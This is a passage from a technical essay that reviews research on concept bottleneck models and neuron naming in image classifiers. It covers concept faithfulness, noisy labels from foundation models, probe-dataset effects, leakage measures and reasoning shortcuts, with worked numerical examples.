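In this example, the teacher is the model that uses only the sea, and a photograph shows a ship if and only if it shows a hull. The teacher's output is 1 on 500 of the 1,000 photographs and 0 on the others, so $R$ is 0.5 or −0.5. The score is $250/\sqrt{500}\approx 11.2$ for "sea" and $230/\sqrt{500}\approx 10.3$ for "hull", because 20 of the 500 photographs with a hull don't show the sea. AnyBottle picks "sea", and the residual drops to zero, so adding "hull" could not reduce it further. The finished bottleneck agrees with the teacher on every photograph and therefore makes the same 40 mistakes.

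Stammer and colleagues state this limitation but did not test it on a teacher with a known shortcut. They expect people to notice shortcuts more easily in a short list of concepts. This is plausible, since the image tasks needed between 34 and 447 concepts instead of thousands, but a person still has to recognise that a concept such as "sea" is a shortcut.

The reported results also don't establish how faithful the bottlenecks are. With trained teachers, the bottlenecks' accuracy was at most about two percentage points below the teacher's on all eight image and text datasets, but models with the same accuracy can make different predictions. The final layer is trained on the true labels, not the teacher's outputs. For one weak teacher, which sorted sentences from medical abstracts, the bottleneck was 16 percentage points more accurate than the teacher, so the two must often have disagreed.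 The higher accuracy is welcome in a new classifier, but auditing the teacher would require training the final layer on the teacher's outputs and measuring agreement input by input.

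## Do extracted concepts mean what their names say?

A rule can match a model on every photograph and still mislead readers if one of its concepts is misnamed. For example, the rule might be "hull and sea, therefore ship", where the score named "sea" measures how blue the picture is. In a harbour where the water is always blue and nothing else is blue, the rule has perfect fidelity, but its readers will believe something false about the model.

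Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study this problem in bottlenecks that researchers add to an already trained network. The encoder stays unchanged. A projection $\pi$, usually a single linear layer, turns the activation vector into concept scores, and a new classifier predicts the class from these scores. By their definition, the projection is faithful if it minimises the average error

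$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim\text{task}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(M^{\text{enc}}(x)),\,c\big)$$

where $c$ contains the true concepts of image $x$ and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the scores are from them. This property is concept faithfulness. The class doesn't appear in the formula, and the average covers only the images of the task. A score that tracks "sea" in holiday pictures can therefore be unfaithful in harbour photographs.

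### Why meaningless concepts can predict well

Researchers usually judge such a bottleneck by its class accuracy, but random concepts can achieve high accuracy too. Suppose an encoder outputs three numbers that always have the form $(z_1,\,z_2,\,z_1+z_2)$, where $z_1$ is 1 if there is a hull and $z_2$ is 1 if there is sea. We pick two directions at random, say $(1,-1,2)$ and $(2,1,-1)$, and name their scores "crane" and "seagull":

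$$\text{crane}=z_1-z_2+2(z_1+z_2)=3z_1+z_2,\qquad \text{seagull}=2z_1+z_2-(z_1+z_2)=z_1$$

A linear classifier can now compute

$$2\cdot\text{crane}-3\cdot\text{seagull}=3z_1+2z_2$$

and predict "ship" when the result is at least 4, which requires both a hull and sea. The predictions are right, but the explanation would be that cranes count for a ship and seagulls count against it.

This works because the three numbers vary in only two independent ways, so two random scores are enough to recover them. In general, suppose the activation vectors lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, so that $a=Uz$ for a matrix $U$ with $m$ columns. A random matrix $P$ with at least $m$ rows gives the scores $s=PUz$, and with probability 1 we can reverse this step:

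$$a=U(PU)^{+}s$$

The new classifier can thus rebuild the original activation vector and apply the original head to it. Real activation vectors probably lie near a curved surface, not in a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on a theorem about random projections that preserve distances. The number of projections required grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the number of neurons. Exact recovery by a linear classifier is proved only for the flat case.

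They tested the idea by freezing random projections and training only the classifier after them. As the number of projections grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random projections. A similar reason probably explains why a trained network recovered most predictions from Kumar and Ahuja's random directions.

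### Learning a concept from the wrong pictures or the wrong labels

Analysts rarely have concept labels for their own images. They can learn the concepts from another, labelled collection, such as Broden, which combines several annotated photograph datasets. A concept such as "sea" means the same thing in both collections, but the pictures look different, which is called covariate shift.

For example, suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, the first for water and the second for blue. In the labelled collection, every picture of the sea gives $(1,1)$ and every other picture gives $(0,0)$, so a sea score that weights both numbers by one half classifies every picture correctly. But in a harbour with grey water and blue containers, the grey sea gives $(1,0)$ and a container on land gives $(0,1)$. Both score 0.5, so no threshold can separate them.

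The other solution is to have a pretrained model label the analyst's own images. The pictures are then the right ones, but the labels contain mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the condition under which these mistakes do no harm, for a linear projection with one of the standard losses. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the label used in training, $c^*(x)$ the true one, $s(x)$ the learned score and $a_j(x)$ the activation of neuron $j$. Training has finished when

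$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x)-\tilde c(x))\,a_j(x)\big]=0\quad\text{for every }j$$

The score would also be the best one for the true labels if the same equation held with $c^*$ in place of $\tilde c$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\,a_j(x)\big]=0\quad\text{for every }j$$

The mistakes must average out to zero when we weight them by the activation of any neuron.

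Of the earlier 100 photographs, 5 show only a hull, 5 show only sea and the rest show both or neither. Suppose the labelling model outputs "sea" exactly when it detects a hull. Its error is then $+1$ on each photograph with only a hull and $-1$ on each with only sea. For a neuron that outputs 1 when there is a hull and 0 otherwise, the average of error times output is $5/100=0.05$, so the condition fails. If the labels were graded scores, 0.2 too high on a random half of the photographs and 0.2 too low on the rest, the average would be about zero for every neuron.

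Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat randomly flipped yes-or-no labels as noise that cancels. Such flips don't strictly meet the condition, because they can only lower the label of a photograph with sea and only raise the label of one without it. If a quarter of the labels flip, the labels average 0.75 for photographs with sea and 0.25 for the others. The learned scores move towards the middle, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups. Random flips are therefore fairly harmless for a predicate, but not for a graded score.

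### The correct rule reveals the errors

To measure the damage, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes on a white background. Each picture in the task shows one object, whose colour, shape and texture determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. They predicted the class from the concept scores both with a classifier trained on those scores and with the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes. The rule can't compensate for concepts that mean something other than what their names say.

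| Source of the concept scores | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all have the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, out-of-distribution patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
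| Task pictures, true labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Grounding DINO is an object detector that can search for any phrase, and DINOv3 is an image model used here with text descriptions. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule does little better than guessing, which would be right 1 time in 36 (2.8%). The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, so someone who checked only its column would accept all eight bottlenecks.

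Concept accuracy is also misleading. Grounding DINO scores 85%, even though it had difficulty detecting the concepts. Each picture has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from it. With three colours, three shapes and four textures, for example, a labelling model that always answered "absent" would be right about seven concepts out of ten without identifying any class.

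The second row has the opposite pattern, with a concept accuracy of 70% and a class accuracy of 99%. The concept directions were nearly correct (their average cosine similarity to the true directions was 0.97), so the errors probably come from the threshold. The correct rule can still work if the scores rank the right colour above the others. But a predicate that is wrong 30% of the time would be a poor basis for a logical explanation.

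Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO has the lowest average correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so they call Grounding DINO the preferred choice under this criterion. The correct rule reverses the order, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3. The bottlenecks also differ in how they use the labels, which may explain part of the reversal. According to their own analysis, errors do harm when they are both large and correlated. A correlation doesn't measure how large the errors are, so it isn't enough on its own for choosing a labelling model.

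Elements is an unusually hard test for models trained on photographs, and the encoder was a small five-layer network. On bird photographs, the errors of all three labelling models also correlated with the activations for the 50 concepts examined, which confirms that systematic errors occur in real images. But Schmalwasser and colleagues didn't apply a correct rule to the bird photographs, so we don't know how much these errors would lower the rule's accuracy.

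### Labels from foundation models on photographs

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from foundation models (large pretrained models used for many tasks) with labels from people. The datasets are Shapes3d (computer-drawn objects), CelebA (celebrity faces) and CUB (birds). The quality of the models' labels varied greatly. For birds, 97% of Grounding DINO's positive labels were right, and it found 90% of the concepts present. For the computer-drawn objects, the figures were 18% and 64%. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, had 92% and 66% for birds but only 13% for both measures on the drawn objects.

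They then trained bottlenecks on the labels, using the same list of concepts each time. In the table, the class score is an F1 score. The concept score is the area under a curve, and it measures how well the scores separate images with a concept from images without it.

| Dataset | Class, human labels | Concept, human labels | Class, CLIP | Concept, CLIP | Class, Grounding DINO | Concept, Grounding DINO |
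|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| CUB | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

On CelebA, where the task was to predict a person's gender from 39 other attributes, replacing human labels with CLIP's raised the class score but nearly halved the concept score. On birds, CLIP's labels gave almost the same class score as human labels, but the concepts were far worse. The pattern from Elements therefore also appears in photographs. Good labels help, since Grounding DINO was accurate on birds and its bottleneck's concepts were much better there.

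The absolute concept scores are hard to interpret. Debole and colleagues describe the measure as the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random scores. A value of 0.31 would therefore mean that the scores tend to rank images without the concept above images with it. It would be strange for so many models to do this, so I would use the numbers only to compare the models. The labelling models are also much weaker than the best multimodal models of 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still be systematic.

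### A different probe dataset gives a different explanation

Names can change even when people made all the labels and the network stays the same. Methods that name neurons or learn concept vectors run the network on a probe dataset, a collection of images with concept labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, both part of Broden.

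They named 123 neurons with each dataset, and 60 of them received very different names. Neuron 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They also fitted simple linear explanations of the classifier's predictions. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For corn fields, "dog" mattered only with Pascal, in which 12% of images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

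The concept vectors for 32 shared concepts were almost perpendicular between the two datasets, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. This low similarity is weaker evidence than the names. In the Elements experiment, the directions learned by the bottleneck trained on randomly noisy labels had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to the true directions, yet the bottleneck still got 98% of the concepts right. Two very different directions can give similar scores if they differ mostly in ways along which the activations never vary. Applying each dataset's vectors to the other dataset's images would be a better test of whether the vectors mean the same thing.

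Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether the network could have used the named concepts. Linear classifiers trained on a similar network's activations recognised most concepts less well than the network recognised the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 on their measure of average precision, while "toilet" scored 39.9, "shower" 18.8 and "bathtub" 11.1. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than showers, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms mainly by their showers. Some of the difference may come from small or poorly labelled objects, but a rule that uses "shower" would still rely on a classifier with a low score.

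Some variation in names comes from the particular images in a probe dataset, even if the dataset is of the right kind. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured match between a neuron and a name can be from the true one. For intersection over union (IoU) with $N$ candidate names, the error for every name is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

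$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images in which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. With 1,000 candidate names, 500 such images and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 0.10. The single concepts that Mu and Andreas matched to their scene network had an average IoU of only 0.059, although they counted pixels and not whole images.

Yan and colleagues also offer a practical test. They draw 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, name the neuron using each, and report the smallest set of names that covers at least 95 of the 100 results. A neuron's name is more trustworthy if this set contains one name than if it contains six. They prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right name, assuming that the right name is among the candidates and clearly beats the others. But the proof treats the 100 datasets as independent,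 although they all reuse the same images, which weakens the guarantee. Resampling Pascal also can't show that using ADE20k would have changed the neuron's name from "horse" to "pool table".

### Do people agree on names?

There is little evidence on how consistently people name extracted concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues' participants often chose different words for the same group of image segments. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), five people named what a bird classifier's activation maps highlighted. They recognised a visual concept in a significant fraction of the images, with some differences between individuals, but five people are too few to estimate how large these differences usually are.

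People can also name the same concept differently without either being wrong. The labels in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), which names groups of words in a language model, include both "sport" and the narrower "football". Two people who chose different levels would understand each other, but the predicates "about sport" and "about football" are true of different texts, so a rule that is correct with one may be wrong with the other.

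A naming study should also let participants say that they see no concept. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 participants could answer "no pattern" when asked to name a set of images. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) asked separately whether the images had something in common and whether the automatically chosen name described it. Without these options, participants may invent a name for a random collection, and researchers will count it as a success.

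People may overlook a concept in a picture even when they agree on its name. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts on a list were present. Participants found 72% of the concepts present when the list had 8, 61% when it had 16 and 57% when it had 32. A person checking a long rule against a photograph will therefore often misjudge whether its conditions hold, even if the concept scores are perfect.

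### What better concepts cost

The most direct remedy is to label concepts on the task's own images, which gave perfect results on Elements. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants took a median of 46 seconds to check an image for 32 concepts, so one person would need about 13 hours for 1,000 images. Participants also missed 43% of the concepts present, so several people would have to check each image. Debole and colleagues suggest asking people only about the concepts that the foundation model labels badly. This would save much of the work, but finding those concepts still requires some human labels.

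Estimating the domain shift needs no concept labels for the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell whether an activation vector comes from the labelled collection or from the task. If it is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of new vectors, the estimated divergence is $\hat d=2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 if it can only guess and 2 if it never fails. A theorem from domain adaptation then limits the concept error:

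$$\text{error on task}\ \leq\ \text{error on labelled collection}+\tfrac12\hat d+\Omega+\lambda$$

The term $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single projection can achieve on the two collections. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of the vectors, $\tfrac12\hat d$ is 0.9, so the bound allows almost any error. Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat $\lambda$ as negligible because "sea" means the same in both collections. This shared meaning ensures that one correct rule exists, but a linear projection may not be able to express it.

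The estimate is more useful for choosing between labelled collections. Its correlation with the actual increase in concept error was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 for birds. The design of the bird test may have strengthened the correlation, though. The test took each concept's positive examples from one collection and its negative examples from the other, so a concept classifier could succeed in training just by telling the collections apart. It would then fail on the task precisely when the collections were easy to distinguish.

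Neither remedy replaces checking each predicate on examples not used to name it. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, did this for the 64 neurons in one layer of a scene classifier, using Dalal, Rayan and colleagues' web-search method and 80% condition. They confirmed 32 names, and 29 of those neurons also activated significantly more strongly for images found with their own names than for other images. But the confirmed neurons responded to between 23% and 78% of images found with other names.

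The "fence" neuron responded to 99% of fence images and 78% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show a fence, it will respond to about 99 of them and to about 700 of the rest, so only 12% of its responses will be to photographs with a fence. For "crosswalk", one of the most selective neurons (81% and 23%), the share would be 28% if crosswalks were equally common. Inferring a fence from the "fence" neuron's activity would therefore usually be wrong, even though the name passed both tests.

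Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, propose attaching false-alarm rates to neuron names. A neuron named "buffet" exceeded 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without a buffet. They conclude that a detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but 12.4% is the share of images without a buffet that trigger a detection, not the share of detections that are wrong. If 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet, there will be about 123 false alarms, so over 90% of the detections will be wrong. The rate also didn't hold for another image collection, ADE20k, where it was 25.8% after crowd workers had added missing labels to 1,050 images.

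Combining neurons can reduce false alarms. One neuron named "skyscraper" activated above zero for 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of other images. When Dalal and colleagues required three such neurons to be active together, the figures fell to 95% and 29%. Requiring all three to exceed 20% of the maximum activation reduced false alarms to 3%, though a higher threshold also misses more skyscrapers.

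To estimate how often a concept is present when its predicate is true, an analyst can randomly sample task images on which the predicate is true and ask people whether they show the concept. Under Yan and colleagues' formula, 100 images are enough to estimate this share to within 14 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 400 images to within 7. Checking 400 images for each of 30 predicates in a rule set would take 12,000 judgements. Finding images where the concept is present but the predicate is false would require a second sample for each predicate, drawn from images on which it is false.

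## Does a model built to reason over concepts avoid these problems?

The main argument for building concept bottleneck models is that they predict the class from concept scores alone, so we don't have to approximate the head with a formula. For example, if a model predicts the class when $3H+2S+C$ is at least 4, it follows the rule $H\wedge(S\vee C)$, and an abductive explanation derived from this rule holds for the model itself.

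Such a model replaces an existing classifier instead of explaining it. Even the new model avoids these problems only if the class depends solely on whether the concepts are present, and each concept has the meaning its name suggests. Training can produce a model that violates both conditions.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

A bottleneck consists of a concept encoder $g$, which turns the input into concept scores, and a label predictor $f$, which turns the scores into a class. In independent training, researchers train $f$ on the true concepts, so it never sees the encoder's scores until the model is in use. In sequential training, they train $g$ first, freeze it and then train $f$ on its scores. In joint training, they minimise both errors at once:

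$$\mathcal L_y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_c\big(g(x),\,c\big)$$

The first term compares the predicted class with the true class $y$, the second compares the scores with the true concepts $c$, and $\lambda$ weights the second term.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several kinds of bottleneck on the CUB bird photographs. With graded concept scores, class accuracy was 70.8% for joint training and 63.9% for independent training, compared with 91.9% for a network without a bottleneck. Both bottleneck models predicted 95.6% of the concepts correctly, so better concept recognition doesn't explain the jointly trained model's higher class accuracy. Its label predictor may have adapted to the encoder's typical mistakes, or its concept scores may contain information besides the concepts.

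Concept embeddings give the label predictor even more to work with. A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, $v^+$ for "present" and $v^-$ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability $p$:

$$p\,v^+ + (1-p)\,v^-$$

The label predictor receives this mixture instead of a single number. A version trained to respond well to corrections reached 75.9% on the birds. But both vectors depend on the input, and nobody knows what their individual entries mean.

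### A new rule for every input

In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) try to combine the accuracy of embeddings with a readable rule. Their model, the Deep Concept Reasoner, uses the embeddings only to write the rule, then applies it to the concepts' truth degrees, which are numbers between 0 and 1.

For each class, one small network reads a concept's embedding and decides whether the concept should appear in the rule as it is or with "not" in front. A second network decides whether the concept is relevant, with a relevance $r_i$ between 0 and 1. If $\ell_i$ is the truth degree of concept $i$, or 1 minus that degree if the concept is negated, the prediction is

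$$\hat y=\min_i\ \max(1-r_i,\ \ell_i)$$

This is a conjunction in Gödel logic. An irrelevant concept contributes 1, which can't lower the minimum. A harbour photograph with a hull and sea could give the following values for the class "ship":

| Concept | Truth degree | Form in the rule | Relevance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hull | 0.9 | $H$ | 1 | 0.9 |
| sea | 0.8 | $S$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| crane | 0.1 | $\neg C$ | 0 | 1 |

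The rule for this photograph is $H\wedge S$, which is true to degree 0.8. Another photograph might get the rule $H\wedge C$. To describe the whole class, Barbiero and colleagues turn the rules for the training inputs into ordinary true-or-false formulas and join them with "or".

The model found the correct rules in a task where the class was 1 if exactly one of two concepts was present. It also learned to add two handwritten digits without being given the rules of addition. Its accuracy on the addition task was 97.4%, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that had the rules.

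However, a rule generated from the input can justify either answer. For a photograph that shows only the sea, the rule "ship if there is a hull" gives the answer "not a ship", while "ship if there is sea and no hull" gives "ship", and the two networks can generate either rule. The user can check that the answer follows from the rule, but the choice of rule depends on vectors that the user can't read.

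The model's biggest advantage was on tasks where the embeddings contain information that the truth degrees lack. Barbiero and colleagues found improvements of up to about 25% over interpretable competitors on these tasks. The competitors had the same truth degrees, so the extra information probably reached the prediction through the choice of rule.

Some of the published mistakes come from a task whose correct rules require three concepts to be either all present or all absent. For an input with the predicted concepts $(0,1,1)$, the model gave the rule $\neg c_0\wedge c_1\wedge c_2$ for class 1, and for $(0,1,0)$ it gave $\neg c_0\wedge c_1\wedge\neg c_2$ for class 0. Both answers were wrong, and both rules merely list the input's predicted concepts. Barbiero and colleagues attribute these errors to wrongly predicted concepts and acknowledge that the combined class rules may not match the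 model's reasoning exactly. An auditor should therefore collect the rules for many inputs and check whether inputs with the same concepts ever get opposite answers.

### What a score can carry besides its concept

Leakage can also occur without embeddings. Suppose a bottleneck has only one concept, "hull", but a photograph belongs to the class "ship" only if it shows both a hull and sea. Of 100 photographs, 45 show both, 45 show neither, 5 show only a hull and 5 show only sea. If we know only whether a photograph shows a hull, the best rule is to predict "ship" whenever it does, which is right for 95 photographs.

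Joint training could produce a hull score of 0.9 for a hull at sea, 0.6 for a hull on land and 0.1 otherwise. A threshold of 0.5 then makes the hull predicate correct for every photograph. But the score also depends on whether the hull is at sea, so the label predictor can use a threshold of 0.8 and classify all 100 photographs correctly. The explanation "hull, therefore ship" is false for the five hulls on land, even though the hull predicate is accurate and the label predictor has no input except the hull score.

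Correcting a concept score can also make a prediction wrong. A user who sees a hull score of 0.6 for a boat on a trailer may raise it to 1, since the boat clearly has a hull. The prediction then changes from the correct "not ship" to "ship".

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as surplus accuracy:

$$\Lambda=\max\big(\text{accuracy of the model}-\text{best accuracy from the true concepts},\ 0\big)$$

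In the example, the surplus is $1-0.95=0.05$. A positive surplus is clear evidence of leakage, but a surplus of 0 is not evidence against it. If the same model misclassified five other photographs, its accuracy would fall to 95% and the surplus would be 0, but the hull score would still contain information about the sea.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use information theory instead. Their measure is the information that the scores $\hat c$ provide about the class $y$ when the true concepts $c$ are already known:

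$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the class. When there is a hull, the class is "ship" in 45 of 50 cases, so the entropy is 0.47 bits, and when there is no hull, it is zero. The average is 0.23 bits, and the leaky score removes all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.23 bits.

Moreau and colleagues use a third measure, which compares each score with its own concept. They take the information the score provides about the class, subtract the information the true concept provides, and divide the difference by the entropy of the class. A negative result counts as 0.

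The three measures can give different results for the same bottleneck:

| What the "hull" score is | Surplus accuracy | Information given the true concept | Comparison with own concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a hull, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 for a hull at sea, 0.6 for a hull on land, otherwise 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.23 bits | 0.24 |
| 1 for sea, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.23 bits | 0 |

In the last row, the score named "hull" detects the sea. The third measure doesn't reveal this substitution because it compares only amounts of information, and the sea and the hull are equally informative about the class in these photographs.

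The second measure is the most informative of the three but also the hardest to compute. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it by training two classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the concepts and scores together. In synthetic data with controlled leakage, the estimates usually fell when the leakage did. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value. Makonnen and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on actual bottlenecks and leave real datasets to future work.

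### Attempts to remove leakage

Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict which concepts can influence each class by removing connections from the network, so that "T-shirt", for example, depends only on the concept "tops". This prevents a class from using irrelevant concepts, but it would still allow the leaky hull score, because "ship" is supposed to depend on "hull".

Galliamov and colleagues add a penalty on the information that the concept scores contain about the input, while training the scores to remain informative about the class. They measured leakage with two impurity scores, one for individual concepts and one for the whole set. For the jointly trained bottleneck with graded scores, the penalty lowered the individual-concept impurity from 4.7 to 2.0 and the whole-set impurity from 66.3 to 62.3. Class accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%.

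The paper's claim of consistent improvements doesn't hold for its second dataset, AwA2, a set of animal photographs. Across seven kinds of bottleneck and two versions of the penalty, class accuracy rose in six comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Concept accuracy fell in twelve of the fourteen.

The reason for the success on birds is also uncertain. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary bottlenecks sometimes retained less information about the input than the penalised ones, although the penalty is meant to reduce that information. They suggest that the ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. That may be right, but then compression alone can't explain the reduced leakage.

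Missing concepts seem to matter more than the penalty. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the concepts, the first impurity score rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it. Even with the penalty, the model with half the concepts leaked far more than the model with all the concepts and no penalty.

Moreau and colleagues train directly against their own leakage measure. They also replace the linear label predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class and adds up the results. A user can still plot each curve, and the encoder has less reason to hide information in the scores to make up for a predictor that is too simple. These are their results with the smaller of two CLIP models, where the birds come from only 15 of CUB's 200 species:

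| Model | Accuracy, news (%) | Leakage, news | Accuracy, birds (%) | Leakage, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5 | – | 91.3 | – |
| Joint training, linear predictor | 98.1 | 0.388 | 69.8 | 0.063 |
| Independent training | 97.3 | 0.027 | 66.2 | 0.032 |
| Moreau and colleagues' method | 97.7 | 0.005 | 79.3 | 0.026 |

On news, leakage almost disappears and accuracy falls by less than one percentage point. On birds, the method is much more accurate than the other bottlenecks but still 12 points below the model without a bottleneck. With the larger CLIP model, independent training leaked less on birds than the method did (0.025 against 0.045), although Moreau and colleagues say that their method leaks far less than its competitors on every dataset.

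A low score is partly expected when the measure was used in training. Replacing the predicted concepts in news articles with their reference values gives more independent evidence. Moreau and colleagues' model improved steadily as they corrected more concepts, while a competing model with high leakage got worse. This shows that the label predictor uses the concept scores as intended, but the scores could still fail to measure the concepts they are named after, because the reference values come from other models.

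### Is some leakage necessary?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a useful model often needs the leakage these remedies treat as a defect, because real concept lists are incomplete. If nobody has labelled scales, for example, a leak-free model may be unable to recognise reptiles because it can use only the labelled concepts.

The proposal is to allow "benign" leakage, where the representation retains the information about the class that the concepts lack, but keeps it separate from the part that changes when a user corrects a concept. Correcting the hull score would then not change the information about the sea.

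To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the class prediction error when all the predicted concepts are replaced with the true ones. This teaches the label predictor to respond to corrections while still using the additional information. The mathematical argument shows only that the term preserves the missing information. The idea that the two kinds of information also stay separate is a hypothesis, based on neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions.

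The main experiment used only 22 bird concepts. One bottleneck had 500 additional activations without labels, and the other was an independently trained bottleneck without them:

| | With 500 extra activations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy (%) | 73.3 | 47.6 |
| Concept score (area under the curve, %) | 93.7 | 93.9 |

The larger model also responded well to corrections, but only when trained with the extra term. To compare how the two models use concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga looked at the five inputs with the largest weights for each class. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, almost as many as between two training runs of the smaller model (4.5). When the larger model was trained without the extra term, only 2.0 were the same.

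This is a convincing case that leakage need not make corrections useless, and a 26-point gain in accuracy is a strong reason to keep the unnamed activations. But the gain also shows how often they change the answer. Overlap in the largest weights can't show that a set of concepts suffices, because 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. A guarantee would need a limit on how much the unnamed activations can affect the answer, just as it would for the haze that lowered the harbour classifier's score.

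Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with the same concepts could also explain its decisions only partially, because it would be missing concepts too. This is true of explaining why a photograph shows a ship, but not of explaining why the model predicts "ship". If a leak-free model wrongly predicts "ship" for every hull, the rule "hull, therefore ship" fully explains its predictions. The named concepts can't fully explain the accurate model, which leaks, so the choice between the two depends on whether the user needs accuracy or a guarantee that the explanation is complete.

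### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model without any leakage can still have concepts that mean the wrong thing. Suppose a picture belongs to a class if it shows either a dog or a car, but not both. A model receives this rule and the class of every picture, but no labels for dogs or cars. It could learn the opposite of both concepts:

| Dog in picture | Car in picture | Model's "dog" | Model's "car" | Exactly one? |
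|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes | no |

Every prediction is right and follows from the rule even though every concept is wrong, which is called a reasoning shortcut. For a picture with only a dog, the explanation would be "a car and no dog". This meets the definition of an abductive explanation in terms of the model's predicates, but it describes the picture incorrectly.

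None of the three leakage measures detects this. The true concepts already determine the class, so the scores can't provide any accuracy or information beyond them. Negating a concept doesn't change how informative it is, so the third measure is zero as well. Correcting a concept by hand exposes the problem. If a user corrects only "dog" in the picture with a dog, the model's concepts include both "dog" and "car", and its right answer changes to a wrong one.

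We can count how many such solutions a rule allows. Let $\beta$ be the rule, and let $\alpha(c)$ be the concepts that the model predicts when the true ones are $c$. The model gets every class right if

$$\beta(\alpha(c))=\beta(c)\quad\text{for every combination } c \text{ in the data}$$

If the encoder can learn any function $\alpha$, it can map each combination of concepts to any combination of the same class. In the dog-and-car example, each class has two combinations, which gives $2^4=16$ solutions, only one of them correct. The harbour rule $H\wedge(S\vee C)$ has three combinations for "ship" and five for "not ship", so it allows $3^3\cdot 5^5=84{,}375$ solutions. The class labels and the rule therefore determine the concepts completely only if each combination in the data is the only one that gives its class. Almost no useful rule has this property, because classes are meant to group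 different things together.

Restricting the encoder rules out most of the wrong solutions. If a separate network predicts each concept and sees only the part of the picture relevant to it, "dog" can depend only on whether there is a dog, and "car" only on whether there is a car. This leaves 2 of the 16 solutions, the correct one and the one with both concepts negated. A single picture with a correct concept label then rules out the second. Without this restriction, labelling every picture for whether it contains a dog is enough to identify the correct solution, since the rule and the class then determine whether there is a car.

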